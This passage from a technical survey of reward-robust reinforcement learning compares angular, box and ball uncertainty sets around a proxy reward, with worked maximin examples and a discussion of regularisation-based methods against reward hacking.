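Measuring occupancy relative to a reference policy easily repairs the flaw. Karwowski and colleagues project onto D in their appendix on implementation. Projecting the occupancy measures onto D as well, without naming a reference policy, implicitly compares each policy with the point nearest the origin among all solutions of the flow equations. In the three-action example this point is the uniform policy. In other environments it can have negative entries, and then it is not the occupancy measure of any policy. Choosing the reference policy explicitly is therefore better, especially since the choice affects ‖x⊥‖ and, through it, the maximin policy.

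### Computing the maximin policy

Like any worst case over a set of rewards, the worst-case improvement is concave in the occupancy measure, so every local maximum over the polytope is global. The concavity also follows from the formula, because x∥ is linear in x, ‖x⊥‖ is convex, and sin θ is never negative. Karwowski and colleagues call the improvement convex in their proof, but this is evidently a slip, since they draw the right conclusion.

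To solve the problem, introduce a number t that bounds the norm:

maximise cos θ · x∥ − sin θ · t
subject to ‖x⊥‖ ≤ t, x = η − η^{π_ref}, the flow equations, and η ≥ 0.

Everything here is linear except the constraint on the norm, which makes the problem a second-order cone programme. Standard software solves such programmes efficiently.

The same type of programme appears in work on random rewards. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes an earlier model by Delage and Mannor in which the reward vector has a known Gaussian distribution. The planner maximises the return that a policy achieves with probability at least 1 − ε, which equals the expected return minus a multiple of a Euclidean norm. Applied to improvements, this model matches the angular one if the mean reward is the proxy, all errors are perpendicular to it with the same standard deviation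 σ in each direction, and zσ = L tan θ, where z is the Gaussian quantile for 1 − ε. For ε = 5%, z is 1.645, so an angle of 30° corresponds to a σ of about 0.35 L. A reader who finds angles hard to judge can use σ instead, if no perpendicular direction is more prone to error than another.

Converting the optimal η back into a policy requires a convention for states where η is 0 for every action. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) gives every action equal probability in those states.

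#### Why Bellman recursion fails

Planners usually use Bellman recursion instead of large programmes over occupancy measures. It computes the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. The robust version also lets the adversary choose the worst reward at each state. This is correct for rectangular sets, in which the choice at one state does not restrict the choice at another. An angular set is not rectangular. It fixes the length of the whole reward vector and limits its angle, so a larger error at one state leaves less room for error at the others.

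Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that the robust recursion, if run anyway, converges to the value for the smallest set that contains the original one and is rectangular across states. In that larger set, every state can have its worst error at the same time. With 100 states whose worst errors are equally long, the combined error is ten times as long as the error in any one state, so the resulting policy can be far too cautious.

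For a fixed policy, the difficulty disappears. The worst reward is

R_D = L (cos θ · u − sin θ · x⊥ / ‖x⊥‖),

and ordinary Bellman recursion with this reward evaluates the policy. Trouble returns at the improvement step, because a change of policy in one state changes x⊥ and therefore the worst reward everywhere. Gadot and colleagues meet the same obstacle with ball sets and turn to policy gradients, which adjust all the action probabilities by small steps under the current worst reward. They prove that their method converges to the global optimum, using the smoothness of the worst-case return. For the angular set this proof does not carry over as it stands, since the norm ‖x⊥‖ has a kink where x⊥ = 0, and the best policy may lie exactly there.

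Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat worst-case rewards as a special case of a wider class of objectives. They point out that in larger problems, where the objective is written in terms of a policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, an objective with a single peak over occupancy measures generally loses this property. Their gradient method is then guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but not to find the best policy. For small environments with known transitions, they can optimise over occupancy measures directly, with a guarantee of finding the best policy.

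Because the angular set is not rectangular, the best policy can also depend on where the process starts. For uncertain transitions, Grand-Clément proves that an uncertainty set is rectangular if and only if every reward function has a policy that is optimal from all starting states at once. In the angular problem, the starting distribution enters through x⊥, which adds up changes in behaviour across the whole environment.

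#### Why the best policy may randomise

Unlike a linear function, a concave one may have its only maximum at a point of the polytope that isn't a corner, and the policy at such a point randomises. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) notes this for concave objectives in general.

Gadot and colleagues prove, however, that if the set of rewards is convex, closed and bounded, some optimal policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. The angular set is not convex, because a mixture of two different rewards of length L is shorter than L. But its convex hull, which adds all such mixtures, gives every policy the same worst case, because a linear function over the hull attains its minimum at one of the original points. The theorem therefore also covers angular sets once we fix the part of the reward outside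 D, which does not affect any improvement.

### Comparing two policies

The worst-case formula also settles when one policy is at least as good as another under every reward in the set. Let d = η^{π_B} − η^{π_A} be the change in occupancy from policy A to policy B, and suppose it is not zero. Policy B is never worse than A if the worst-case value of ⟨d, R⟩ is at least 0. If ψ is now the angle between d and the proxy, this means that ψ + θ is at most 90°, or equivalently that cos ψ ≥ sin θ. Since cos ψ is the proxy gain divided by L‖d‖, the condition becomes

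[ J_R̂(π_B) − J_R̂(π_A) ] / ‖η^{π_B} − η^{π_A}‖ ≥ L sin θ.

The left-hand side is the proxy gain per unit of change in occupancy. Its maximum is L, reached when the policy changes exactly in the proxy's direction. To be safe under every reward in the set, a change must achieve at least 17% of this maximum at an angle of 10°, 50% at 30°, and 87% at 60°.

This is equivalent to Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues, who state that some reward in the set prefers A exactly when the ratio is below L sin θ. They allow angles up to 180°, but the theorem fails above 90°, where sin θ decreases. At 180° it would imply that any change that does not lower the proxy return is safe, even though the set then contains the negative of the proxy reward.

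The test depends only on the sign of ⟨d, R⟩, so the length of the reward doesn't matter and the cone gives the same answer as the angular set. The test also requires no reference policy. The safe changes form a cone around the proxy with a half-angle of 90° − θ, which narrows as the uncertainty grows. Because this cone is convex, the sum of two safe changes is also safe. So if B is safe relative to A and C is safe relative to B, then C is safe relative to A. Many pairs of policies remain unranked because each policy is better under some of the rewards, and for these pairs the planner still needs the maximin criterion. Karwowski and colleagues use the test to decide when to stop training on a proxy.

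### The three-action example

The proxy in the three-action example is (1, 0, −1), so L = √2, and the reference policy is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The direction across the proxy within the plane of the triangle is (1, −2, 1)/√6. For a policy (p₁, p₂, p₃),

x∥ = (p₁ − p₃)/√2 and ‖x⊥‖ = |1 − 3p₂|/√6.

The worst-case improvement is therefore

cos θ · (p₁ − p₃) − sin θ · |1 − 3p₂| / √3.

The penalty depends only on p₂, so for any given p₂ it is best to put the remaining probability on the first action, which gives p₃ = 0 and p₁ = 1 − p₂. Raising p₂ by a small amount δ lowers the proxy gain by δ cos θ. While p₂ is below 1/3, it also lowers the penalty by √3 δ sin θ, so the increase is worthwhile if tan θ exceeds 1/√3, that is, if θ exceeds 30°. Above p₂ = 1/3 the penalty grows again, so raising p₂ further never helps.

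Below 30° the best policy always takes the first action. Between 30° and 90° it is (2/3, 1/3, 0), where the arrow from the reference policy in the proxy's direction reaches the edge of the triangle. At exactly 30° these two policies and all their mixtures tie.

| Angle θ | Worst-case improvement, always action 1 | Worst-case improvement, (2/3, 1/3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 15° | 0.82 | 0.64 |
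| 30° | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 45° | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 60° | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 75° | −0.30 | 0.17 |

The switch happens at 30° because of the rewards at the two ends of the arc, which at that angle are about (1.155, −0.577, −0.577) and (0.577, 0.577, −1.155). The second action ties with the third under the former reward and with the first under the latter. For a planner who always takes the first action, the worst case is (0.577, 0.577, −1.155), under which the improvement is only 0.577. Below 30°, the first action still has a higher reward than the second at that end of the arc, so moving probability to the second action would not raise the worst-case improvement. Above 30°, the second action has the higher reward there, so moving some probability to it does raise the worst-case improvement.

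The planner stops at a weight of 1/3 on the second action because of the reward at the other end of the arc. At 45°, the two extreme rewards are about (1.115, −0.816, −0.299) and (0.299, 0.816, −1.115). The mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0) has an improvement of 0.47 under both. More weight on the second action would lower the improvement under the first reward, which gives that action −0.816, and less weight would lower it under the second.

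The pairwise test gives the same threshold. The change from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to the first action alone is (1/3, −1/3, 0). It gains 1/3 in proxy return over a distance of √2/3, a ratio of 0.71, which is half of L. The change is therefore safe under every reward in the set only if sin θ is at most 1/2, which means θ is at most 30°. The change from the reference policy to the first action has a ratio of 87% of L, so it is safe up to 60°.

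Above 60°, each of the three deterministic policies, which always take the same action, is worse than the reference policy under some reward in the set, so none of them guarantees an improvement. The mixture still guarantees one, as in the two-scenario example from Petrik and colleagues.

Randomising helps because the planner has to commit before the adversary chooses. If θ is 45° and the adversary had to reveal its reward first, its best choice would be (0.577, 0.577, −1.155), and the planner would achieve an improvement of 0.58 instead of 0.47. Gadot and colleagues prove that the order of the two choices does not matter for convex sets, so an adversary that may also use mixtures of rewards loses nothing by going first. Its best mixture here is about (0.47, 0.47, −0.94), which is too short a vector to belong to the angular set. The first and second actions are equally good under this reward,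 and no policy improves on the reference by more than 0.47.

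## Box and ball uncertainty sets

An angular set limits the direction of the true reward. Most robust planners instead limit the errors in its entries. They take the true reward to be R̂ + e, where R̂ is the proxy and the error e can be any vector in some set E. If E contains −e whenever it contains e, a policy's worst-case return is

min_{e ∈ E} ⟨η, R̂ + e⟩ = ⟨η, R̂⟩ − max_{e ∈ E} ⟨η, e⟩.

The robust objective is thus the proxy return minus a penalty, and the shape of E determines which behaviour the penalty discourages. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) uses this fact to connect robust planning with regularisation, the practice of adding a penalty to the training objective. The connection was already well known in statistics but was newer in reinforcement learning. An extended version of the paper, *Twice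 Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), lists only four other reinforcement learning studies that draw it.

### Boxes

A box set gives each entry of the reward vector its own interval:

R̂(s, a) − w(s, a) ≤ R(s, a) ≤ R̂(s, a) + w(s, a).

Occupancies are never negative, so lowering an entry of the reward can never raise the return. The worst reward for every policy is therefore the lower corner of the box, R̂ − w, and robust planning reduces to ordinary planning with this pessimistic reward. Standard Bellman recursion solves it, and some deterministic policy is optimal. The upper ends of the intervals do not affect the solution.

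For the three-action proxy (1, 0, −1) with half-widths of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the pessimistic reward is (−0.5, −0.2, −1.2), so the planner takes the second action. If all three half-widths were equal, the planner would take the first action however wide the box, because every policy's return would fall by the same amount. More generally, the half-widths affect the choice of policy only through their projection onto D, the space of differences between occupancy measures. A designer who plans for worst-case return with a box therefore has to know where the proxy is less reliable, since knowing only how unreliable it is overall doesn't help.

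In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) study random rewards whose distributions are uncertain. The true reward distribution of each state-action pair can be any within a given distance of the simulator's, and the adversary chooses it separately for each pair. Expected return depends only on the mean rewards, so this set amounts to a box on the means.

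The choice of distance determines the widths of that box. The simplest Wasserstein distance is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With this distance, a radius of ρ lets every mean fall by up to ρ. Unless a lower limit on rewards prevents this, the box is uniform and does not affect the policy. With the chi-squared divergence and a small radius ρ, a mean can fall by up to √ρ times the standard deviation of the reward, so the planner favors less noisy rewards.

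Dam and colleagues put similar sets around the transition probabilities and build both into Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures from the current state. They prove that after n simulations the error in the estimated robust value is of order 1/√n, the same rate as for ordinary tree search. On a gambling problem and the grid world Frozen Lake, their planner did better than ordinary tree search when the environment differed from the simulator.

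### A separate ball for each state

Derman and colleagues also bound the errors of all the actions in a state jointly. In state s, the error vector e_s has one entry per action and a Euclidean length of at most α_s. Let π_s be the list of the policy's action probabilities in that state. The adversary minimises ⟨π_s, e_s⟩, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at least −α_s‖π_s‖. The error −α_s π_s/‖π_s‖ attains this bound, so the robust value of a state satisfies

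v(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ R̂(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ] − α_s‖π_s‖.

Values here leave out the factor 1 − γ. The worst-case error is largest for the actions the policy takes most often. The norm ‖π_s‖ is 1 for a deterministic policy and 1/√|A| for a uniform one, so randomising lowers the penalty.

Randomising helps only when the radius is fairly large. With one state and two actions whose proxy rewards differ by 1, the best policy always takes the better action if the radius is at most 1, because even an error that falls entirely on that action leaves it at least as good as the other. With a radius of 2, the best policy takes the better action about 69% of the time.

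For other norms, the penalty uses the dual norm, which is a vector's largest inner product with any vector of norm 1. The dual of L_p is L_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. If each state's set limits the largest error (p = ∞), the set is a box with equal widths within each state. The penalty is then α_s times the sum of the action probabilities, which is α_s, so randomising no longer reduces it.

#### Rectangularity

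The recursion above works because the set is rectangular, so the adversary can choose the worst error in each state separately. In a box, the errors of different actions in the same state are also independent. The appendix to *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* shows that the box's penalty in state s is Σ_a π(a | s) w(s, a). This penalty is linear in the action probabilities, so a deterministic policy suffices.

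Researchers adopted rectangularity mainly to make computation tractable. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, return is not linear in the unknowns, and the robust problem can be intractable without rectangularity or a similar structure. Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is unnecessary when only the rewards are uncertain, since return is linear in the reward. When both transitions and rewards are uncertain and rewards may depend on the next state, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, although the set is convex and rectangular.

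A rectangular set also cannot represent errors that are linked across states. In an example from Grand-Clément, only the first step counts, and the agent starts in either of two states with equal probability. An unknown number t between 0 and 1 determines the rewards. The best action in the first state gives a reward of 1 − t. In the second state, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2t − 1. An agent sure to start in the second state should take the safe action. But an agent that may start in either state should take the risky action half the time, because a high t lowers its reward in the first state and raises the risky action's reward in the second. This raises its worst-case expected reward from 0 to 1/4. A planner that assumed the worst t separately in each state would always choose the safe action in the second state.

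Planning with rectangular sets is fast when the penalty has a closed form. Derman and colleagues timed three planners on a grid of 25 squares, with uncertain rewards and transitions. Ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds, planning with the closed-form penalty took 0.03 seconds, and planning with a numerical solver for each worst case took 118.6 seconds. The two robust methods assign the same values to a policy, so the difference between their times comes from the solver.

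### One ball for the whole reward

Gadot and colleagues drop rectangularity and bound the error over all state-action pairs at once: ‖R − R̂‖_p ≤ α. The same argument as for one state, now applied to the whole occupancy measure, gives the worst-case return

⟨η, R̂⟩ − α‖η‖_q.

The worst reward for pair (s, a) is R̂(s, a) − α (η(s, a)/‖η‖_q)^(q−1). The choice of p determines how the adversary spreads its budget:

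| Limit on the error | Amount subtracted from each reward | Penalty on the return |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors (p = 1) | α from the most visited pair, nothing from the others | α times the largest entry of η |
| Euclidean length (p = 2) | α η(s, a)/‖η‖₂, in proportion to visits | α‖η‖₂ |
| Largest single error (p = ∞) | α from every pair | α |

If several pairs tie for most visited, the adversary with p = 1 can divide its budget among them. The ball with p = ∞ is the uniform box, which has no effect on the policy. The other two balls favour policies that spread their visits over the whole environment, whereas a per-state ball only favours spreading them over the actions within each state.

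Suppose an agent that maximizes worst-case return can either stay in one state with a proxy reward of 1 or divide its time equally among four states with a proxy reward of 0.8, taking a single action in each. With a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 around the whole reward, staying in one state has a worst-case return of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The occupancy measure of the four-state option has length 0.5, so its worst-case return is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the agent chooses it. With a separate ball of radius 0.5 for each state, both options lose 0.5, so the agent stays in one state.

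The choice between these sets depends on how errors arise. If one mistake could corrupt the rewards of all four states together, visiting all four gives no protection, and a coupled ball of this radius would understate the risk. If the designer expects the total error to be limited but doesn't know which states it will affect, spreading visits across the states protects the agent.

#### Why the robust Bellman recursion uses too large a set

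As with angular sets, the robust recursion solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. For a coupled ball, this larger set consists of per-state balls of radius α, because the whole budget could fall on any one state.

In the Euclidean case, let η_s be the part of η that belongs to state s. The correct penalty is α √(Σ_s ‖η_s‖²), but the recursion uses α Σ_s ‖η_s‖. On the four-state route, this doubles the penalty from 0.25 to 0.5. In general, the recursion can multiply the penalty by as much as the square root of the number of states.

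#### Computing the policy

In small environments, one can optimise directly over occupancy measures by solving a linear programme for p = 1 or a second-order cone programme for p = 2. With the policy-gradient method of Gadot and colleagues, the shortfall from the best worst-case return after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k if p is strictly between 1 and infinity. The method requires the frequency with which the current policy visits each state-action pair, which a neural network estimates in larger problems. Their results also extend to weighted norms, which turn balls into ellipsoids like those estimated from preference data.

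There is again a stationary optimal policy, and Grand-Clément shows that this holds even when the uncertainty set is not convex. Every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, so the two have the same return under every reward.

Seeing its rewards can raise an agent's guaranteed return if the uncertainty set is angular, but not if the set is convex, like a box or a ball. A convex set contains a reward under which no policy earns more than the maximin return. In the three-action example at 45 degrees, a patient agent could try each action, learn the reward and approach the improvement of 0.58, which otherwise requires the adversary to reveal its reward first.

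#### Experiments with coupled balls

Gadot and colleagues first compared the coupled ball with per-state balls in a small environment with known transitions. They trained policies on a nominal reward and tested each one on 1,000 rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution around that reward, with correlated errors across state-action pairs. Training used no information about the distribution. Policies trained with the coupled ball had a higher average return in the worst 5% of draws, and this average depended less on the choice of radius.

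The coupled ball's policies are more stable partly because the set is smaller. At the same radius, per-state balls allow a much larger total error, so their policies become cautious at smaller radii. The experiment supports using the coupled ball when the total error is limited, but it doesn't show that it would do better if errors were large in many states at once.

The researchers also ran experiments on two continuous control tasks: Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. In each task the agent lost reward inside a region that stayed fixed in training and changed in testing. When the test region differed greatly from the training region, the robust method outperformed both PPO, a standard algorithm, and training on varied rewards, over ten random seeds. It also outperformed PPO on the original reward, so some of the gain may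 come from a general benefit of regularisation and not from robustness to reward errors.

### When the baseline is a reference policy

For worst-case improvement, the change in occupancy x = η^π − η^{π_ref} replaces η, and x_s is its part for state s. The improvement in proxy return is ⟨x, R̂⟩, and the same calculation as before gives the penalties, here with Euclidean balls:

| Set | Penalty on worst-case return | Penalty on worst-case improvement |
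|---|---|---|
| Box | Sum of w(s, a) η(s, a) | Sum of w(s, a) times the absolute value of x(s, a) |
| One ball per state | Σ_s α_s‖η_s‖ | Σ_s α_s‖x_s‖ |
| One ball for the whole reward | α‖η‖ | α‖x‖ |

Entries of x can be negative, which changes the conclusions about boxes. If the policy visits a pair less often than the reference policy does, the worst case is that the pair's reward is higher than the proxy indicates, so the upper ends of the intervals matter. Even a uniform box affects the choice of policy, because it penalises every departure from the reference policy's visits. A wide enough box makes the planner keep the reference policy.

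Rectangular sets also lose their computational advantage. The adversary's best choice in a state depends on whether the policy visits that state more or less often than the reference policy does, which in turn depends on how the policy behaves in other states. Ordinary Bellman recursion therefore fails even for a box. Optimisation over occupancy measures still works, using a linear programme for a box and a second-order cone programme for Euclidean balls.

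The penalty for a single Euclidean ball resembles the angular one, but it applies to the whole of x, including the part that raises the proxy return. The angular set penalises only the part of x perpendicular to the proxy, and scales down the proxy gain by cos θ. A ball of radius less than L also confines the true reward to a cone around the proxy, but rewards in the ball differ in length as well as direction.

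### Entropy regularisation as reward robustness

Many learning algorithms add a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, usually to encourage exploration. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the best policy under such a regularised objective also solves a robust problem, because it is optimal under a worst-case adversarial reward. They show that this holds for other regularisers too.

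Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out the uncertainty set behind the KL penalty, which discourages departures from an initial policy π₀. Let β be the penalty coefficient and let Δ(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − R(s, a) be the amount by which the true reward falls short of the proxy. The set contains every reward for which, in each state,

Σ_a π₀(a | s) exp(Δ(s, a)/β) ≤ 1.

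To see why, fix a state and write q(a) = π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β). The numbers q(a) are positive and add up to at most 1, and Δ(a) = β log(q(a)/π₀(a)). The expected shortfall under a policy π is β Σ_a π(a) log(q(a)/π₀(a)). This is largest when q = π, where it equals β times the KL divergence of π from π₀. The worst-case return therefore equals the KL-penalised return.

The worst shortfall, β log(π(a)/π₀(a)), is positive for actions the policy takes more often than π₀ and negative for actions it takes less often. The adversary can lower one reward in a state only if it raises another. In a grid world from Brekelmans and colleagues, the agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. Against the best policy, the worst reward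 makes all the actions the policy uses equally good.

The uncertainty set for a KL penalty has no upper limit on rewards, so it is neither a box nor a ball. The reward of an action can fall by at most β log(1/π₀(a)), which is 0.69β for an action that π₀ takes half the time and 4.6β for one that it takes 1% of the time. The penalty therefore protects more against errors about actions that are rare under π₀, which makes sense if the designer checked the proxy on the behaviour of π₀. It can't cover a larger drop in reward unless the designer raises β. The set is rectangular across states, but applying the penalty to occupancy measures instead of action probabilities gives a coupled set, with one constraint for the whole environment.

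#### The set behind an entropy bonus

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, derive a similar set for the entropy bonus and reach the puzzling conclusion that the trained policy is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. One of their examples has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. With an entropy coefficient of 1, the best policy takes the first action with probability 0.73, and the worst reward function in the set assigns 2.31 to both actions. The original reward function assigns less than this to each action, so it lies outside the set.

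Brekelmans and colleagues trace the problem to a constant, β times the logarithm of the number of actions, which is the only difference between an entropy bonus and a KL penalty relative to the uniform policy. Both lead to the same policy, but they imply different sets. With the KL penalty, the worst reward in the example is 1.62 for either action, and the set does contain the original reward. The plots of Eysenbach and Levine also suggested that a stronger entropy bonus could reduce robustness, but with the KL penalty, a larger coefficient always enlarges the set.

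A regularised objective does not determine a unique uncertainty set, since many sets share the same worst case. Derman and colleagues obtain the entropy and KL penalties from boxes whose lower ends depend on the policy. Eysenbach and Levine's set also depends on the policy, because its constraint is an average over the states that the policy visits. Such sets are mathematically valid, but they are hard to interpret as what the designer knows, because that knowledge should not change with the policy under evaluation. The per-state KL set does not depend on the policy.

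Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks. Agents earned high ordinary returns whether or not they were trained with the entropy bonus, but only those trained with it did well under the worst reward in the set. This is weak evidence because training with the bonus maximises exactly this test score. The worst reward is the original reward minus log π, so the score equals the ordinary return plus the entropy.

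Their tests with changed environments are more informative, though they do not concern rewards. In a simulated peg-insertion task, the researchers searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Only the agent trained with the entropy bonus still succeeded at displacements of 1.5 and 2 centimetres. In another task, an unexpected push moved the object partway through, and only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient withstood large disturbances.

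### Removing shaping from the set

Boxes, balls and entropy sets contain many rewards that differ only by potential shaping and so rank policies identically. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) replace each group of such rewards with a single representative. Shaping accounts for |S| of the reward vector's |S||A| dimensions, or half if each state has two actions, so this replacement can shrink the adversary's search space considerably.

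This replacement provably leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, so any benefit has to come from easier optimisation. With exact gradients, an adversary would never move in a shaping direction, because doing so would not lower the return. But practical algorithms estimate gradients from a limited number of trials, and the noise can move the adversary between equivalent rewards, so it may settle before it finds a harmful one.

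Projecting every candidate reward would be slow, so Liu, Summa and colleagues project only the proxy and train with the corresponding regulariser. This maximises a lower bound on the robust objective, and the bound is exact for the entropy and KL sets. In their experiments across several kinds of task, the method earned higher returns than other robust algorithms, needed fewer training steps and lost less when the rewards changed.

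The proof requires that shaping leave each policy's return unchanged, not just the ranking of policies. The researchers ensure this by setting the potential of the starting state to zero. Their example shows why the condition matters. An agent chooses between two actions whose rewards can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the difference between the rewards affects the ranking. If these rewards make up the whole return, every policy has a worst-case return of 0 under the original box. One suggested representative sets the second action's reward to 0, and the maximin policy then always takes the second action. Another centres the two rewards around zero, and the maximin policy then takes each action half the time.

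The choice of zero point determines the policy, as in the two-action example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Maximising worst-case improvement over a fixed reference policy removes this dependence.

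## When the three sets choose different policies

The size of an angular set is an angle, while the sizes of boxes and balls are amounts of reward, so we need to convert between the two before comparing the policies they lead to. A natural way to convert a Euclidean ball is to take the smallest cone around the proxy that contains the ball. When the criterion is worst-case improvement over a reference policy, we can do this conversion within D.

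### From a ball to a cone

Let ε be the radius of the ball and L the length of the proxy's projection. The ball's projection onto D is again a ball of radius ε. If ε is less than L, the rays from the origin that make the largest angle with the proxy and still touch this ball are tangent to it. The origin, the centre of the ball and the point of tangency form a right-angled triangle. Its hypotenuse is L, and the side opposite the angle at the origin is ε, so

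sin θ = ε / L.

A radius of 50% of the proxy's length corresponds to an angle of 30°, 71% to 45° and 87% to 60°. When ε = L, the ball contains the zero reward, under which all policies tie. When ε > L, it contains rewards in every direction, so no change of policy is safe and the planner keeps the reference policy.

The ball contains rewards in every direction of the cone, but their lengths vary. In the proxy's direction they range from L − ε to L + ε, and at the edge of the cone the only length is L cos θ. Every reward in the angular set has length L. Neither set contains the other, because the ball includes rewards of other lengths and excludes those of length L at angle θ, which are 2L sin(θ/2) from the proxy, slightly more than ε.

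A cautious designer might enlarge the ball until it covers the whole angular set, but this can reduce the guaranteed improvement. At 60° the ball needs radius L, so it contains the zero reward and guarantees no improvement. The angular set at 60° still guarantees an improvement of 0.33 in the three-action example.

### The same pairwise guarantees

An uncertainty set certifies a change from policy A to policy B if B is at least as good as A under every reward in the set. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a strict version of this test for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. They point out that an uncertified change is not necessarily harmful.

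A ball with ε < L and the angular set with sin θ = ε/L certify exactly the same changes. To prove this, let d = η^{π_B} − η^{π_A} be the change in occupancy, and suppose it is not zero. The lowest value of ⟨d, R⟩ over the ball is ⟨d, R̂⟩ − ε‖d‖, so the ball certifies the change if and only if

⟨d, R̂⟩ / ‖d‖ ≥ ε.

For the angular set, the same ratio must be at least L sin θ, which equals ε. The two sets give the same test because it depends only on the directions of the rewards, which are the same in both sets.

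The pairwise test of Karwowski and colleagues therefore works equally well for a designer who believes the true reward lies in a ball of radius L sin θ. The same policies are sure to improve on the reference policy under both the angular set and this ball. A planner that switches between the two sets may choose a different policy from this group, but it will never choose one that is unsafe under the other set.

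### Why the maximin policies can still differ

For a change in occupancy x, with a component x∥ along the proxy and a component x⊥ across it, the worst-case improvements are

- angular set: L (cos θ · x∥ − sin θ · ‖x⊥‖)
- matching ball: L (x∥ − sin θ · ‖x‖).

The ball's penalty, unlike the angular one, also applies to movement along the proxy.

In this example, the proxy has length 1 and the angle is 30°, so the ball has radius 0.5. The planner can choose between two policies. Policy A moves 1 unit along the proxy and none across it, written (1, 0). Policy C moves 1.5 units along the proxy and 1 unit across it, written (1.5, 1).

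| Policy | Proxy gain | Worst case, angular set | Worst case, ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.866 | 0.500 |
| C = (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.799 | 0.599 |

As the second column shows, A has 0.5 less proxy gain than C but no movement across the proxy. With the angular set, C's extra gain is worth only 0.43 in the worst case, while its movement across the proxy lowers its worst-case value by 0.5, so the planner chooses A. With the ball, A has a penalty of 0.5 even though it moves only in the proxy's direction. C's penalty is 0.90, which is 0.40 more than A's. This difference is smaller than C's extra proxy gain of 0.5, so the planner chooses C.

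In the ball, A's worst reward is (0.5, 0), the proxy at half its size. This reward ranks all policies exactly as the proxy does, so A loses half of its guaranteed improvement to an error that gives no reason to prefer another policy. C's worst reward is about (0.58, −0.28). Maximin planning compares A's result under the first reward with C's result under the second, so uncertainty about scale can change which policy it chooses. The pairwise guarantees do not settle the choice between A and C, since each is better than the other under some rewards in either set.

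The difference has a consistent direction. Let ψ be the angle between x and the proxy, and ask how much extra movement along the proxy makes up for one small unit of extra movement across it. With the angular set the answer is always tan θ. With the ball it is

sin θ sin ψ / (1 − sin θ cos ψ),

which is 0 when x points along the proxy. It reaches its maximum, tan θ, only at ψ = 90° − θ, where both guarantees have fallen to zero. At matching sizes, the planner with the ball therefore accepts sideways movement more readily. Ties aside, its maximin policy has at least as high a proxy return as the angular one: if the angular policy had the higher proxy return, the extra gain would justify the extra sideways movement at the rate tan θ, and so also at the ball's lower rate.

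#### A published pair of methods

Two methods against reward hacking differ in just this way. Laidlaw and colleagues train policies with Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which maximises

J_R̂(π) − σ √(1 − r²) · √χ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward over the state-action pairs that this policy visits, and χ² is the sum of x(s, a)²/η^{π_ref}(s, a) over all state-action pairs. χ² is the squared length of x in a norm that depends on the reference policy's visits. In that norm, and with r = cos θ, the penalty equals that of the matching ball.

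Liu and colleagues replace √χ² with √(χ² − g²), where g is the gain in proxy return divided by σ. By Pythagoras' theorem, subtracting g² leaves only the movement perpendicular to the proxy. They also multiply the proxy gain by r, which gives the objective for the fixed-angle set.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the improvement in true reward, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least (g − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r. This bound is 0.58 for policy A and 0.69 for policy C, while the exact worst cases are 0.87 and 0.80. The bound is positive for exactly the same policies as the exact value, so it is a sound test for reward hacking. It is less suitable as an objective because it understates the guaranteed improvement by different amounts for different policies.

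### The three-action example with a ball and a box

In the three-action example, the angular planner takes the first action alone below 30° and uses the mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0) from there to 90°. For the matching ball, it is again best never to take the third action. If q is the probability of the second action, the worst-case improvement is

1 − q − 2 sin θ · √(1/3 − q + q²).

At q = 0 its slope is √3 sin θ − 1, so mixing pays once sin θ exceeds 1/√3. This happens at about 35.3°, or a radius of 0.82. From there on the best value is

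q = 1/2 − 1/√(12(4 sin²θ − 1)),

which rises gradually and reaches 1/3 only at 90°.

| Angle θ | Radius of the ball | Probability of action 2, angular set | Probability of action 2, ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25° | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 33° | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 40° | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 60° | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 75° | 1.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

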